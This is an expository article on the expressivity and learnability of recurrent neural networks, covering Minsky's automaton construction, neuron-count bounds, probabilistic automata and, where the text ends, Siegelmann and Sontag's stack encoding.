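# What recurrent networks and reservoir computers can represent, and what training reliably learns

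## Representing a solution and learning it

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state, a vector of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the current item. A network of fixed size can therefore process a sequence of any length, which makes it comparable to the machines of classical computation theory. According to the lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wrote about such networks in 1943, as "nerve nets with circles", and Stephen Kleene recast them as finite automata in 1956.

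Theorists have since proved that recurrent networks with enough neurons and the right weights can imitate ever larger classes of machine. These results, called universality theorems, show that suitable weights exist. In practice, people train networks by starting with random weights and adjusting them on examples, and the theorems don't guarantee that this training will end anywhere near the weights in the proofs.

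### The machines

The simplest recurrent network, often named after Jeffrey Elman, updates its hidden state h by the rule

h_t = f(U h_(t-1) + V x_t + b)

The vector x_t represents the t-th symbol and is typically all zeros except for a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) calls U the recurrence matrix and V the input matrix; b is a constant offset. The nonlinear function f acts on each entry separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with ten neurons and a two-symbol alphabet has 100 weights in U, 20 in V and 10 in b, plus a starting state h_0. Two variants matter later. Gated networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the best known, compute extra multipliers at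 each step that control how much of the old state to keep. Linear recurrent networks drop f, so for a given input the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector.

A further layer, the readout, turns the hidden state into an answer. For a yes-or-no question, *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The network accepts the string if the probability is at least one half.

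A finite automaton is much simpler. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. This kind is called deterministic because there is only one possible next state at each step. The automaton reads a string symbol by symbol, follows the table, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A regular language is the set of all strings that some finite automaton accepts.

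The running example is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. Only "odd" is accepting. On the string 1011, the automaton passes through odd, odd, even and odd, so it accepts. Although the automaton is small, parity is a demanding test because flipping any one symbol in the string flips the answer. A network therefore cannot compute parity from an approximate summary of the input or from the last few symbols. Each step also requires the exclusive or of the old state and the new symbol, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. A single layer of neurons cannot compute this function, but a small recurrent network with hand-picked weights can still compute parity.

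Parity is also the smallest case of state tracking, the task of reporting an automaton's current state after each symbol or at the end. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example in a few lines of code. Three variables x, y and z start with the values 0, 1 and 2. The program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again, and the task is to report the final value of x, which is 2. Following such a program requires remembering which of six possible arrangements is current, and the order of the swaps matters, whereas the order of the symbols doesn't matter in parity.

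A reservoir computer uses the same update, but its designer usually draws U, V and b at random, perhaps rescales them, and then keeps them fixed. Training changes only the readout. Herbert Jaeger introduced the idea in 2001 as the echo state network, and Wolfgang Maass and colleagues arrived at it independently in 2002 with spiking neurons. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form, in which the output is a matrix W_out times the hidden state, and linear regression fits W_out by minimising the squared error against the target. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so there is no search that could get stuck. Any failure comes from the random reservoir, whose states may not contain the information the readout needs.

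A reservoir has the echo state property when its hidden state depends only on the input history, not on the starting state. In practice, users discard an initial stretch of states so that the effect of the starting state can die away. A reservoir has fading memory when inputs from the distant past have a vanishing effect on the present output. Parity lacks fading memory because the first symbol affects the result as much as the latest one, even a thousand steps later.

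Training an ordinary recurrent network adjusts all its weights, usually by gradient descent with backpropagation through time. The trainer collects strings with their correct answers and chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For yes-or-no answers, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Starting from random weights, the network runs on a small batch of strings. The algorithm treats each run as a chain of identical layers, one per symbol, and works backwards along it to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Because the layers share the same weights, it adds up the contributions from all the steps. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. On long strings, the contributions from early steps can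 shrink to almost nothing, which is one reason to doubt that training will always find a solution. Another is that the algorithm uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so the result can depend on the starting weights.

### Four questions

"Can a recurrent network do parity?" sounds like a single question. It is at least four:

1. Do weights that solve the task exist for some size of network?
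2. Do they exist at this size?
3. Does this training procedure find them from this data, and in what share of runs?
4. Do the weights it finds stay correct on longer sequences, and under small errors in the hidden state?

The questions of whether a network can represent a solution and whether it can learn one differ in their quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is" of a mathematical statement. A universality theorem for automata answers the first question. It states that for every automaton there is a size, and for that size there are weights, such that for every string the network gives the automaton's answer. The size comes after the automaton, so it may grow with the automaton, and no single network has to imitate them all. The string comes last, so one setting of the weights has to work for infinitely many strings. If the weights could depend on the length of the string, the statement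 would be nearly trivial, because there are only finitely many strings up to any given length and a large enough network could store all the answers.

Whether a recurrent network can represent a solution at all depends on what values its neurons may store. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) starts from conflicting results in the literature. Some proofs show that recurrent networks are equivalent to Turing machines, the general model of a computer with unlimited memory, while others show that they are equivalent to finite automata. Both kinds of proof are correct, but they assume different arithmetic.

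The second question is separate because real networks have a fixed number of neurons. Answering it requires a bound on how many neurons are sufficient, or how many are necessary, to implement an automaton with a given number of states. Expressivity usually means what a network can do with some choice of weights, either at a given size or at any size.

Learnability depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the network, and it is a matter of probability. If no suitable weights exist at a given size, training cannot find them, but even if they are proven to exist, the chance of finding them could be anywhere from zero to one. Butoi and colleagues observe that expressivity results typically don't establish whether training can reach the solutions, and that the training algorithm's bias may make the set of solvable problems much smaller than the theorems suggest. Shakerinava and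 colleagues also distinguish what a model can express from what standard algorithms reliably learn, and add the question of whether either predicts performance on real tasks.

The phrase "from this data" in the third question deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a claim such as "LSTMs can learn parity" is incomplete unless it specifies the dataset. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment as a chain: an automaton generates a dataset, the dataset shapes a trained model, and the experimenter scores the model against the automaton. Its example is an automaton with random choices and two branches, one producing strings of a's and the other a version of parity. A single parameter sets how often the automaton enters the parity branch. When this parameter is lowered, a model may well do badly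 on parity, but the reason is unclear because there are fewer parity strings to learn from, the typical string length has changed, and parity may simply be hard for that type of network. The paper therefore fixes the exact number of parity examples instead of letting it vary along with everything else.

The fourth question has two parts, and a network can meet one without meeting the other. Length generalisation means staying correct on sequences longer than any seen in training. An exact solution, meaning weights that carry out the automaton correctly at every length, has this property by definition, but no experiment can check every length. Both Shakerinava and colleagues and Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, train on sequences of up to 60 symbols, test on sequences of up to 1,000, and record the longest length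 at which accuracy stays at around 90 per cent. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't establish exactness, because it stops at 1,000 symbols and allows some wrong answers.

Chung and colleagues argue that a network must both follow the automaton on clean runs and correct small disturbances that push the hidden state towards the wrong answer. Suppose that a network stores "even" as 0 and "odd" as 1, that the readout divides them at one half, and that each step moves the stored number 0.001 towards the wrong value. After 60 steps the number is off by 0.06 and every answer is still right. After 500 steps it reaches the dividing line, and the answers start to fail. A network that pulled its state back towards 0 or 1 at each step would avoid this failure. Both networks give the same answers on short strings, so both would count as having learned parity if the training data contained only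 short strings.

### What "reliably" means

Training involves chance because the initial weights are random, and usually the order of the examples is too. Researchers control both with a seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end at quite different weights. Cotterell and colleagues note that results can vary widely between runs of the same initialisation strategy. Saying that a procedure reliably learns parity therefore means that, from most or nearly all random starts, it ends at weights that pass the test.

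The results of different training runs can form separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models, and not a recurrent one) from hundreds of random seeds on addition and counting, then tested them on longer inputs than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer inputs and one that did not. An average then combines two quantities that matter separately, the probability that a run succeeds and the quality of a successful run. If half the runs solve parity perfectly and the other half guess, the mean accuracy is 75 per cent, although each run scores either 100 per cent or about 50 per cent.

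Many papers report only the best run. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) criticize this practice in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* because the expected best result rises with the number of runs, so the score depends on the researchers' computing budget as well as the network. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it.

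The effect is starker when runs either succeed or fail. If each run succeeds with probability p, the best of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a network learns parity in one run out of five, the best of three runs succeeds 49 per cent of the time and the median of three only 10 per cent. The gap widens with more runs. With twenty-one, the best succeeds 99 per cent of the time, while the median is almost always a failure, which accurately reflects the typical run.

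Searching over settings increases n further. Shakerinava and colleagues tried three state sizes, three learning rates and three learning-rate schedules, with three seeds each, so each figure they report is the best of 81 runs. If every run had the same one-in-fifty chance of success, such a search would produce at least one success about four times in five. Chung and colleagues likewise report the best configuration from a grid that includes three seeds.

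The best run is poor evidence of what training usually does, but it still has uses. Bajgar and colleagues accept it when a practitioner trains several models and deploys the best one, provided that the number of runs is fixed and stated. It is also the right statistic for asking whether a network can represent a solution at all, since one success is enough to show that it can. Butoi and colleagues accordingly test expressivity separately from inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others.

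*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), a guide for research on automated network design, recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over seeds, or the median and quartiles when the noise is skewed. When runs split cleanly into successes and failures, it is better to report the share of successes and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because a procedure that works half the time will still succeed in three out of three runs one time in eight.

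If even the best of 81 runs fails, every run has failed, which is strong evidence against the training procedure. If each run had even a one-in-twenty chance of success, all 81 would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Suitable weights may still exist even if training does not find them.

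## Building a finite automaton from neurons, and how many it takes

The oldest universality theorem for recurrent networks is that they can simulate any finite automaton, and its proof gives the weights explicitly. Siegelmann (1996), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata*, credits the argument to McCulloch and Pitts and to Kleene. It uses McCulloch and Pitts's threshold neurons, which output 1 when their weighted input exceeds a fixed level and 0 otherwise. These neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, and a circuit of gates can compute any finite table. An automaton is a finite table plus a memory of the current state, and connections that loop back supply the memory. Kleene also showed that the sets of strings such networks can recognise are the regular languages.

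If every neuron takes one time step, a circuit several layers deep needs several steps to process each symbol, but the simple recurrent network has only one. Marvin Minsky solved this problem in 1954, and again in a 1967 book, with a network that completes each transition in one step.

### Minsky's construction

Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, write out the construction for the simple recurrent network. Its nonlinear function f is the threshold function, which gives 1 for any number above zero and 0 for everything else. For an automaton with m states and k symbols, the network has mk neurons, one for each pair of a state and a symbol. The neuron (q, y) should be active exactly when the automaton is in state q and the last symbol it read was y, so only one neuron is active at any moment.

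The weights come straight from the transition table:

- The recurrent weight from neuron (p, x) to neuron (q, y) is 1 if the automaton moves from p to q on reading y, and 0 otherwise. The old symbol x makes no difference.
- The input weight from symbol y to neuron (q, y) is 1 if some transition on y leads to q. All other input weights are 0.
- The offset of every neuron is −1.

Neuron (q, y) therefore receives 1 if the previous state leads to q on symbol y, another 1 if the new symbol is y, and a constant −1. The total is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 or −1 otherwise. The neuron fires only when the total is 1, so it acts as an AND gate. Because the automaton is deterministic, exactly one neuron fires at each step. If the right neuron is active after t symbols, the right one is also active after t + 1, which proves by induction that the network is correct on strings of every length. Errors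 cannot build up because each neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1.

Using one neuron per state would take fewer neurons, but it fails on parity. A single "odd" neuron would have to fire after (even, 1) and (odd, 0) but not after (even, 0) or (odd, 1). This is the exclusive or, which no single threshold neuron can compute. Minsky's network splits "odd" into two neurons, one for each possible last symbol, so each neuron only has to compute an AND.

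The parity network has four neurons. In the names below, E and O stand for the current state, even or odd, and the digit is the last symbol read. Each row lists the weights into one neuron.

| Neuron | from E0 | from O0 | from E1 | from O1 | from symbol 0 | from symbol 1 | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| O0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| E1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
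| O1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The automaton starts in "even", so the network can start with either E0 or E1 active. Starting from E0, it processes the string 1, 0, 1 as follows.

| Symbol | Active before | Total at E0 | Total at O0 | Total at E1 | Total at O1 | Active after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | O1 |
| 0 | O1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | O0 |
| 1 | O0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | E1 |

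The readout adds the outputs of O0 and O1 and subtracts one half. After the input 1, 0, 1, the result is −1/2, so the network rejects the string, which is correct because the string contains two 1s.

Svete and Cotterell point out that the construction does not depend on the threshold function. The only totals that occur are −1, 0 and 1, and the rectified linear unit, which people use in practice, also maps these to 0, 0 and 1. The four-neuron network therefore works unchanged with either function.

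### Every finite-precision network is an automaton

Conversely, every network of threshold neurons is equivalent to a finite automaton. A network of D threshold neurons has at most 2^D joint patterns of on and off. If each pattern counts as a state, the update rule gives the next state for every state and symbol, and the readout determines which states are accepting. Šíma and Wiedermann (1995), in *Neural Language Acceptors*, use this argument to prove that threshold networks accept only regular languages.

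The same reasoning applies whenever each neuron has finitely many possible values. Every recurrent network running on a real computer is therefore a finite automaton, as Svete and Cotterell note. This restriction is weak in practice, because a network with 1,000 neurons and 16 bits per neuron has up to 2^16,000 states, far more than it could ever visit. The proofs that recurrent networks can imitate Turing machines avoid the restriction by allowing activations of unlimited precision.

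### Smooth neurons

Gradient descent cannot train a network of threshold neurons directly, because the threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Trained networks mostly use functions with a usable slope, such as tanh or the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. These functions never quite reach their limits, so a neuron that should be off outputs a small positive number, and Minsky's argument no longer applies as it stands.

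Siegelmann proved that networks using almost any function of this shape can still simulate a finite automaton. The function must approach one limit far to the left and a different limit far to the right. In Minsky's network, each neuron only has to turn the totals −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 0 and 1. Siegelmann replaces each threshold neuron with three smooth ones and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The three weights must satisfy three linear equations, one for each total, and she shows that steep, shifted copies of the function always make these equations solvable. The next step's incoming weights can form the sum, so the network needs no extra layer. An automaton with m states and k symbols takes 3mk neurons, which is 12 for parity. The sums are exact only if the arithmetic is exact, and Siegelmann does not analyse how rounding errors would build up over a long string.

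Omlin and Giles (1996) address that problem in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They had observed that networks trained to imitate automata often did worse as strings grew longer, and they attributed this to drift in the values representing the states. They construct a network of sigmoid neurons in which the drift provably stays within bounds for strings of any length.

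They use a second-order network, which differs from the simple recurrent network in that each weight multiplies the product of a neuron's output and an input symbol. This builds the AND of state and symbol into the connections, so one neuron per state is enough. One more neuron gives the answer, for a total of m + 1. Parity takes three. All the weights they set have the same size, H:

- If the automaton moves from state j to state i on a symbol, the weight from neuron j to neuron i for that symbol is +H.
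- If the automaton leaves state j on a symbol, the weight from neuron j to itself for that symbol is −H, which switches the neuron off.
- The weight from neuron j to the answer neuron is +H if the next state is accepting and −H if it is not.
- Every neuron has an offset of −H/2.

Whether the states stay apart depends on H. In the simplest case, a neuron receives a single signal x from the previous step and outputs

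1/(1 + e^(−H(x − 1/2)))

The network applies this function to a value again at every step. With H = 3, a signal that starts at 1 falls to 0.82, then 0.72, 0.66 and 0.62, and keeps falling towards 0.5. A signal that starts at 0 rises towards 0.5 in the same way, so "on" and "off" eventually become indistinguishable. With H = 8, even an "on" signal that has degraded to 0.6 recovers to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, and settles near 0.979, while "off" signals settle near 0.021.

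The change comes at H = 4 because the function's slope at its midpoint is H/4. When this slope is at most 1, the midpoint is the only value the function leaves unchanged, and it attracts all the others. When the slope exceeds 1, the midpoint repels nearby values and two stable levels appear, one low and one high. Small errors then shrink at each step instead of accumulating, as they did in the previous section's parity network.

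A strength just above 4 is not enough for most automata, because their neurons receive more than one signal. If many states lead to state i on the same symbol, neuron i receives a small input from each of those states' neurons, even when all of them are meant to be off. In Omlin and Giles's worst-case analysis, the low level at H = 8 exists with two such inputs but not with four, and without it "off" neurons drift up until they are on. The strength that guarantees stability therefore depends on the largest number of transitions that enter any one state on the same symbol. This number is fixed for a given automaton, so a finite H is enough for strings of any length.

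Omlin and Giles also tested the construction on a randomly generated automaton with 100 states. They ran a network of 101 neurons on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each, raising the strength H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. Performance improved sharply between 5 and 6, and the network made no errors above 6.3. They report that an H of about 6 works for random automata regardless of size, but that an automaton in which very many transitions lead to one state needs an H that grows with its size.

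The weights also do not need precise values. Omlin and Giles let all the remaining connections take random values between −W and W and derived conditions on W under which the network still classifies every string correctly. The exact solutions therefore fill a region of weight space instead of isolated points, which a search starting from random weights would have almost no chance of finding.

### How many neurons are necessary

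Minsky's network needs two million neurons for an automaton with a million states and two symbols, and only one neuron is active at a time. D neurons have 2^D patterns, so 20 neurons have enough patterns to give each of the million states its own. Could 20 neurons, or log m for m states (all logarithms here are to base 2), implement the automaton?

Parity shows that a network with as many firing patterns as the automaton has states may still be too small. Parity has two states and one threshold neuron has two patterns, but that neuron would have to compute the exclusive or of its own previous output and the new symbol, which one threshold neuron cannot do. Two neurons are enough. The first fires if the state was odd, the symbol is 1, or both, and the second fires only if both are true. The first output minus the second is then the new state, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and the recurrent weights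 can compute this difference without an extra neuron.

A counting argument shows that, for large m, log m neurons are not enough to build every automaton with m states. A network with fixed weights, starting pattern and output neuron behaves like only one automaton. Networks of a given size can therefore cover all m-state automata only if there are at least as many distinct networks as automata.

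In *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations of finite state machines*, Horne and Hush count at least (2m)^m machines with m states and binary inputs and outputs that differ in behaviour. For a million states, this is about 2 to the power of 21 million.

Although the weights can take infinitely many values, only finitely many networks of a given size behave differently, because a threshold neuron with n binary inputs can compute at most 2^(n²) different functions. In a network of D neurons, each neuron has D + 1 inputs, one from each neuron and one for the current symbol. There are therefore at most 2^(D(D+1)²) networks that behave differently, before counting the choice of starting pattern and output neuron, which adds comparatively little to the exponent. For D = 20 the exponent is 8,820, compared with 21 million for the million-state machines, so twenty neurons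 can implement only a tiny fraction of those machines.

For there to be as many networks of D neurons as automata with m states, D³ must be at least on the order of m log m. This gives the lower bound in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991), which is that some automata with m states need at least on the order of (m log m)^(1/3) neurons. The counting argument shows this for almost all automata, but it doesn't produce an example.

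Alon and colleagues also gave a construction with at most on the order of m^(3/4) neurons, the first to need fewer neurons than states. Horne and Hush reduced this to about √m. They number the states in binary, using log m bits. The transition table then becomes a function from log m + 1 bits, for the state and the symbol, to log m + 1 bits, for the new state and the output. A theorem that Oleg Lupanov published in 1973 shows that about √m threshold neurons arranged in layers can compute any such function. The new state bits are then fed back to the input. All the layers must finish computing before the next symbol arrives, so this network is more general than the simple recurrent network, which updates in one layer.

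Piotr Indyk reached the same order in 1995. According to *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024), he showed that a simple recurrent network needs at most on the order of k√m neurons for an alphabet of k symbols.

Whether √m is the best possible depends on what the network may do with its weights and how it encodes the state. The counting argument shows why, since picking out one machine among (2m)^m takes about m log m bits, all of which the weights must hold. The fewer bits each neuron's weights can usefully hold, the more neurons the network needs.

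With no restrictions, a neuron with D inputs can hold about D² bits, because its weights may need many digits each. A network of D such neurons can therefore hold about D³ bits, which gives the cube-root lower bound above.

Horne and Hush assume instead that the network feeds its state back through only log m neurons, the smallest number that could hold it. At most about 2m combinations of state and symbol can then occur, so many of the functions a neuron could compute agree on every input it receives. Distinguishing those that still differ takes about D log m bits per neuron. The total for D neurons, D² log m, must reach the m log m bits needed to specify the machine, so D must be at least of order √m, which matches their construction. They leave open whether spreading the state over more neurons could reduce the total number of neurons needed.

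If the size of the weights grows no faster than a power of the number of neurons D, each weight holds about log D bits and the network about D² log D. This again gives a bound of √m, which Šíma and Wiedermann report for most automata under the same condition. Svete and colleagues call Indyk's √m optimal without mentioning a condition on the weights, but the counting argument alone doesn't establish that for weights of unlimited size.

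If every weight must be +1 or −1, each weight holds one bit. The network then holds about D² bits, so D must be at least of order √(m log m). Horne and Hush show that this many neurons are also sufficient. Restricting the weights this way increases the number of neurons needed by a factor of only √(log m), which is 8 for a machine with 18 billion billion states.

Limiting the connections raises the number of neurons needed much more. If each neuron may have only two inputs, describing it means specifying those inputs and one of 14 threshold functions, which takes about 2 log D bits. Describing the whole network takes on the order of D log D bits, so D has to grow in proportion to m. Horne and Hush again give a matching construction. Alon and colleagues had already found linear upper and lower bounds under constraints on local structure that they regarded as mild and practically necessary.

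The table below gives the number of neurons needed for a machine with a million states and a two-symbol alphabet, ignoring constant factors except in the last row.

| Formula | Neurons | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| log m | 20 | Enough patterns to number the states, but too few neurons for most automata |
| (m log m)^(1/3) | about 271 | Lower bound of Alon and colleagues, for any weights and any encoding |
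| √m | 1,000 | Construction of Horne and Hush; also a lower bound if log m neurons carry the state, or if weights grow only polynomially |
| √(m log m) | about 4,460 | Sufficient with weights of +1 and −1; also necessary |
| m^(3/4) | about 31,600 | First construction of Alon and colleagues |
| m | 1,000,000 | Sufficient with two inputs per neuron; also necessary if log m neurons carry the state |
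| 2m | 2,000,000 | Minsky's construction |

The smaller networks in this table don't compress the machine. A fully connected network of 1,000 neurons has a million recurrent weights, about one for each state of the machine. It saves neurons by using nearly every connection, while most of the weights in Minsky's network are zero.

### Automata that need far fewer

The lower bounds apply to the typical automaton, whose transition table is essentially random. Automata people care about usually have some structure, which sometimes makes it possible to build them with a number of neurons proportional to log m.

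The simplest case is the n-gram model, in which the next symbol depends only on the previous n − 1 symbols. With 32 symbols and n = 5, an automaton needs one state for every sequence of four symbols, or 32^4 states, which is just over a million. A network can store the four symbols in four slots of five bits each. At every step it drops the oldest symbol, copies each of the others into the next slot and writes the new symbol into the first. Copying or writing a bit takes one threshold neuron, so the network needs only 20 neurons, which is log₂ m for an automaton with m states.

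Nested brackets are a more interesting case because they resemble the way clauses nest in human language. To check that every closing bracket matches the most recent open one, a machine has to remember all the brackets still open, in order. With b types of bracket and nesting up to depth n, a finite automaton needs on the order of b^n states. According to Svete and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues showed in 2020 that a recurrent network can do it with on the order of n log b neurons.

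The network stores the open brackets as a stack, again in slots. An opening bracket pushes everything down one slot, and a closing bracket moves everything up. A single threshold neuron cannot switch between these two moves, but the network can use the trick from Minsky's construction and keep two copies of the stack, one active only after an opening bracket and the other only after a closing one. Each neuron then again computes an AND of a stored bit and the type of the new symbol. With ten types of bracket and nesting up to six deep, there are more than a million possible stacks. Each slot takes four bits, so two copies of six slots take 48 neurons to follow the open brackets in a well-formed string.

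Svete and colleagues argue against concluding that recurrent networks are especially suited to hierarchical structure. They show that the same construction works for a wider class of machines with a bounded stack, including ones with no nesting, such as n-gram models. In all these machines, each piece of the state changes by a simple rule. When the rule for updating the stack is arbitrary, the savings disappear and the general lower bounds apply again.

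Šíma and Wiedermann reduce the number of neurons in a different way, for languages with short descriptions. A regular expression describes a language by combining single symbols through alternatives, concatenation and repetition. For an expression of length n, they construct a network with on the order of n neurons, roughly one for each symbol in the expression. A neuron fires when its symbol arrives and a neuron that may come before it was active. Several neurons can be active at once, unlike in Minsky's network, so the network follows all possible readings of the string in parallel. They also describe languages with expressions of length n for which any automaton needs on the order of 2^n states. A network for such a language needs at least on the order of n neurons to have enough activity patterns to represent those states, and their construction uses no more than that.

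### The cost of matching probabilities

Everything so far concerns yes-or-no answers. A language model's task is harder because it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The corresponding machine is a probabilistic automaton, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol and for the end of the string.

Svete and Cotterell show that Minsky's construction extends to this case with no extra neurons. The readout of a language model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get one score per symbol. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Only one neuron is active at a time, so the multiplication selects one column of the matrix. If each column contains the logarithms of the right probabilities, the softmax outputs those probabilities.

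In more compact networks, several neurons are active at once, so different states share the same columns and their probabilities can no longer vary independently. Svete and Cotterell prove that the number of neurons must grow linearly with the number of states for some families of probabilistic automata, and linearly with the size of the alphabet for others. They combine the two results into a bound of order mk, which would make Minsky's construction the best possible up to a constant factor, but each theorem covers only one of the two quantities.

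*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the limit more precise. Let R be the rank, or number of linearly independent columns, of the matrix that has one column of scores for each state of the smallest equivalent automaton. Theorem 3.1 shows that, for deterministic automata that give every string a positive probability, any equivalent model with a softmax readout needs a hidden state of at least R numbers. This is because the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so D numbers can produce scores of rank at most D. The bound doesn't depend on how the network computes the hidden state, so it also covers transformers.

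A model with a 1,000-word vocabulary that predicts each word from the previous one can store the previous word in ten threshold neurons. But if the 1,000 sets of next-word probabilities are unrelated, the rank and the minimum size of the hidden state are both about 1,000. The bound is much weaker for a small alphabet, because the rank cannot exceed the number of possible next symbols, counting the end of the string. For a two-symbol alphabet, the rank is at most three, however many states the automaton has.

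The rank bound is necessary but not sufficient, since a hidden state with R numbers may still be too small to carry out the transitions. The bound also applies only to an exact match, and a smaller network might come close enough for practical purposes. Even so, rank was one of the strongest predictors of error when Borenstein and colleagues trained networks on random automata.

No finite-precision network, however large, can exactly represent certain probability distributions. Svete and Cotterell give an example in which an automaton reads an a, chooses one of two branches at random, and then produces a run of b's followed by a c. One branch continues with another b nine times out of ten, and the other only one time in ten. With each b, an observer who sees only the string becomes more confident that the automaton is in the first branch, so the probability that the next symbol is c falls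 from 0.5 to 0.18, then to 0.11, and approaches 0.1 without reaching it. A recurrent network would need infinitely many hidden states to match these probabilities exactly, because its state depends only on the symbols. The automaton doesn't, because its random choice puts it in one of the two branches.

### What a size bound implies for training

Training cannot produce a network smaller than a lower bound allows, but the counting bounds are hard to apply to a particular task. By these bounds, most automata with a million states need hundreds of neurons or more, but the n-gram model above has a million states and needs only 20. Proving that a given network cannot perform a given task requires an argument about that task, such as the rank bound or the requirement that the network have at least as many patterns as the automaton has states.

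The number of possible machines sets a lower bound on the data needed to learn an arbitrary one. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and specifying an arbitrary machine with a million states takes on the order of 20 million bits, so no learner could reliably identify it from fewer than roughly 20 million labelled strings. A network of 1,000 neurons may therefore be large enough to represent the machine but unable to learn it from a dataset of ordinary size. A structured automaton can require far less data, provided that the learner favours the right kind of structure.

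Upper bounds have no such direct implication. Omlin and Giles write of their own construction that "we do not make any claims that such a solution can be learned". Svete and Cotterell think trained language models are unlikely to arrive at Minsky's mechanism, because trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Borenstein and colleagues note that theorems about learning are much harder to prove because they also depend on the algorithm and the data. What networks can represent and what they can learn were long studied separately. Síma and Orponen's survey of the field, *General-Purpose Computation with Neural Networks*, covers many kinds of network but leaves out learning.

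Constructions can still help training by supplying the starting weights. In earlier experiments, Omlin and Giles wrote some of an automaton's transitions into the weights before training. The networks then learned faster, and the gain was roughly proportional to the number of transitions supplied. This is evidence that gradient descent can complete a partly built solution, but it tells us little about training from random weights. The method also requires knowing part of the automaton in advance.

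None of the proofs above supports the idea that tasks needing few neurons are also easier to learn, but some researchers have suggested a link. Horne and Hush suggest that the number of neurons may be related to the efficiency of learning, and Svete and colleagues suggest that a network may be biased towards languages it can represent compactly. The idea is plausible, since a small solution has fewer weights to get right, but parity is a reason for caution. It needs only two threshold neurons, so by this measure it should be about as easy as a task with memory can be. But on random strings, a network that correctly tracks every symbol except one does no better than guessing.

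## Turing machines, unlimited precision and noise

No finite automaton can check that a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because the count can exceed any fixed number of states. A Turing machine can, because its finite control, which works like an automaton, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, moving one cell at a time. A network with a fixed number of neurons has no obvious place for this tape, but *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) stores it in the digits of the neurons' activations.

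### Storing a tape in two numbers

A tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the machine's current position and one for the rest. Moving along the tape takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. Siegelmann and Sontag write each stack of 0s and 1s as a fraction in base 4, with the top symbol as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and the number 0 for an empty stack.

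Their neurons use a clipping function, σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. If the number q represents a stack, the network can operate on it as follows:

- Pushing a symbol s gives q/4 + s/2 + 1/4.
- Reading the top symbol gives σ(4q − 2).
- Popping the top symbol s gives 4q − 2s − 1.
- Testing for an empty stack gives σ(4q), which is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.

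The table starts from a stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from top to bottom.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Stack in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 | 0.859375 | 0.313 |
| Read the top | σ(3.4375 − 2) = σ(1.4375) | 1 | 0.313 |
| Pop the 1 | 3.4375 − 2 − 1 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Read the top | σ(1.75 − 2) = σ(−0.25) | 0 | 0.13 |
| Push a 0 | 0.109375 + 0 + 0.25 | 0.359375 | 0.113 |

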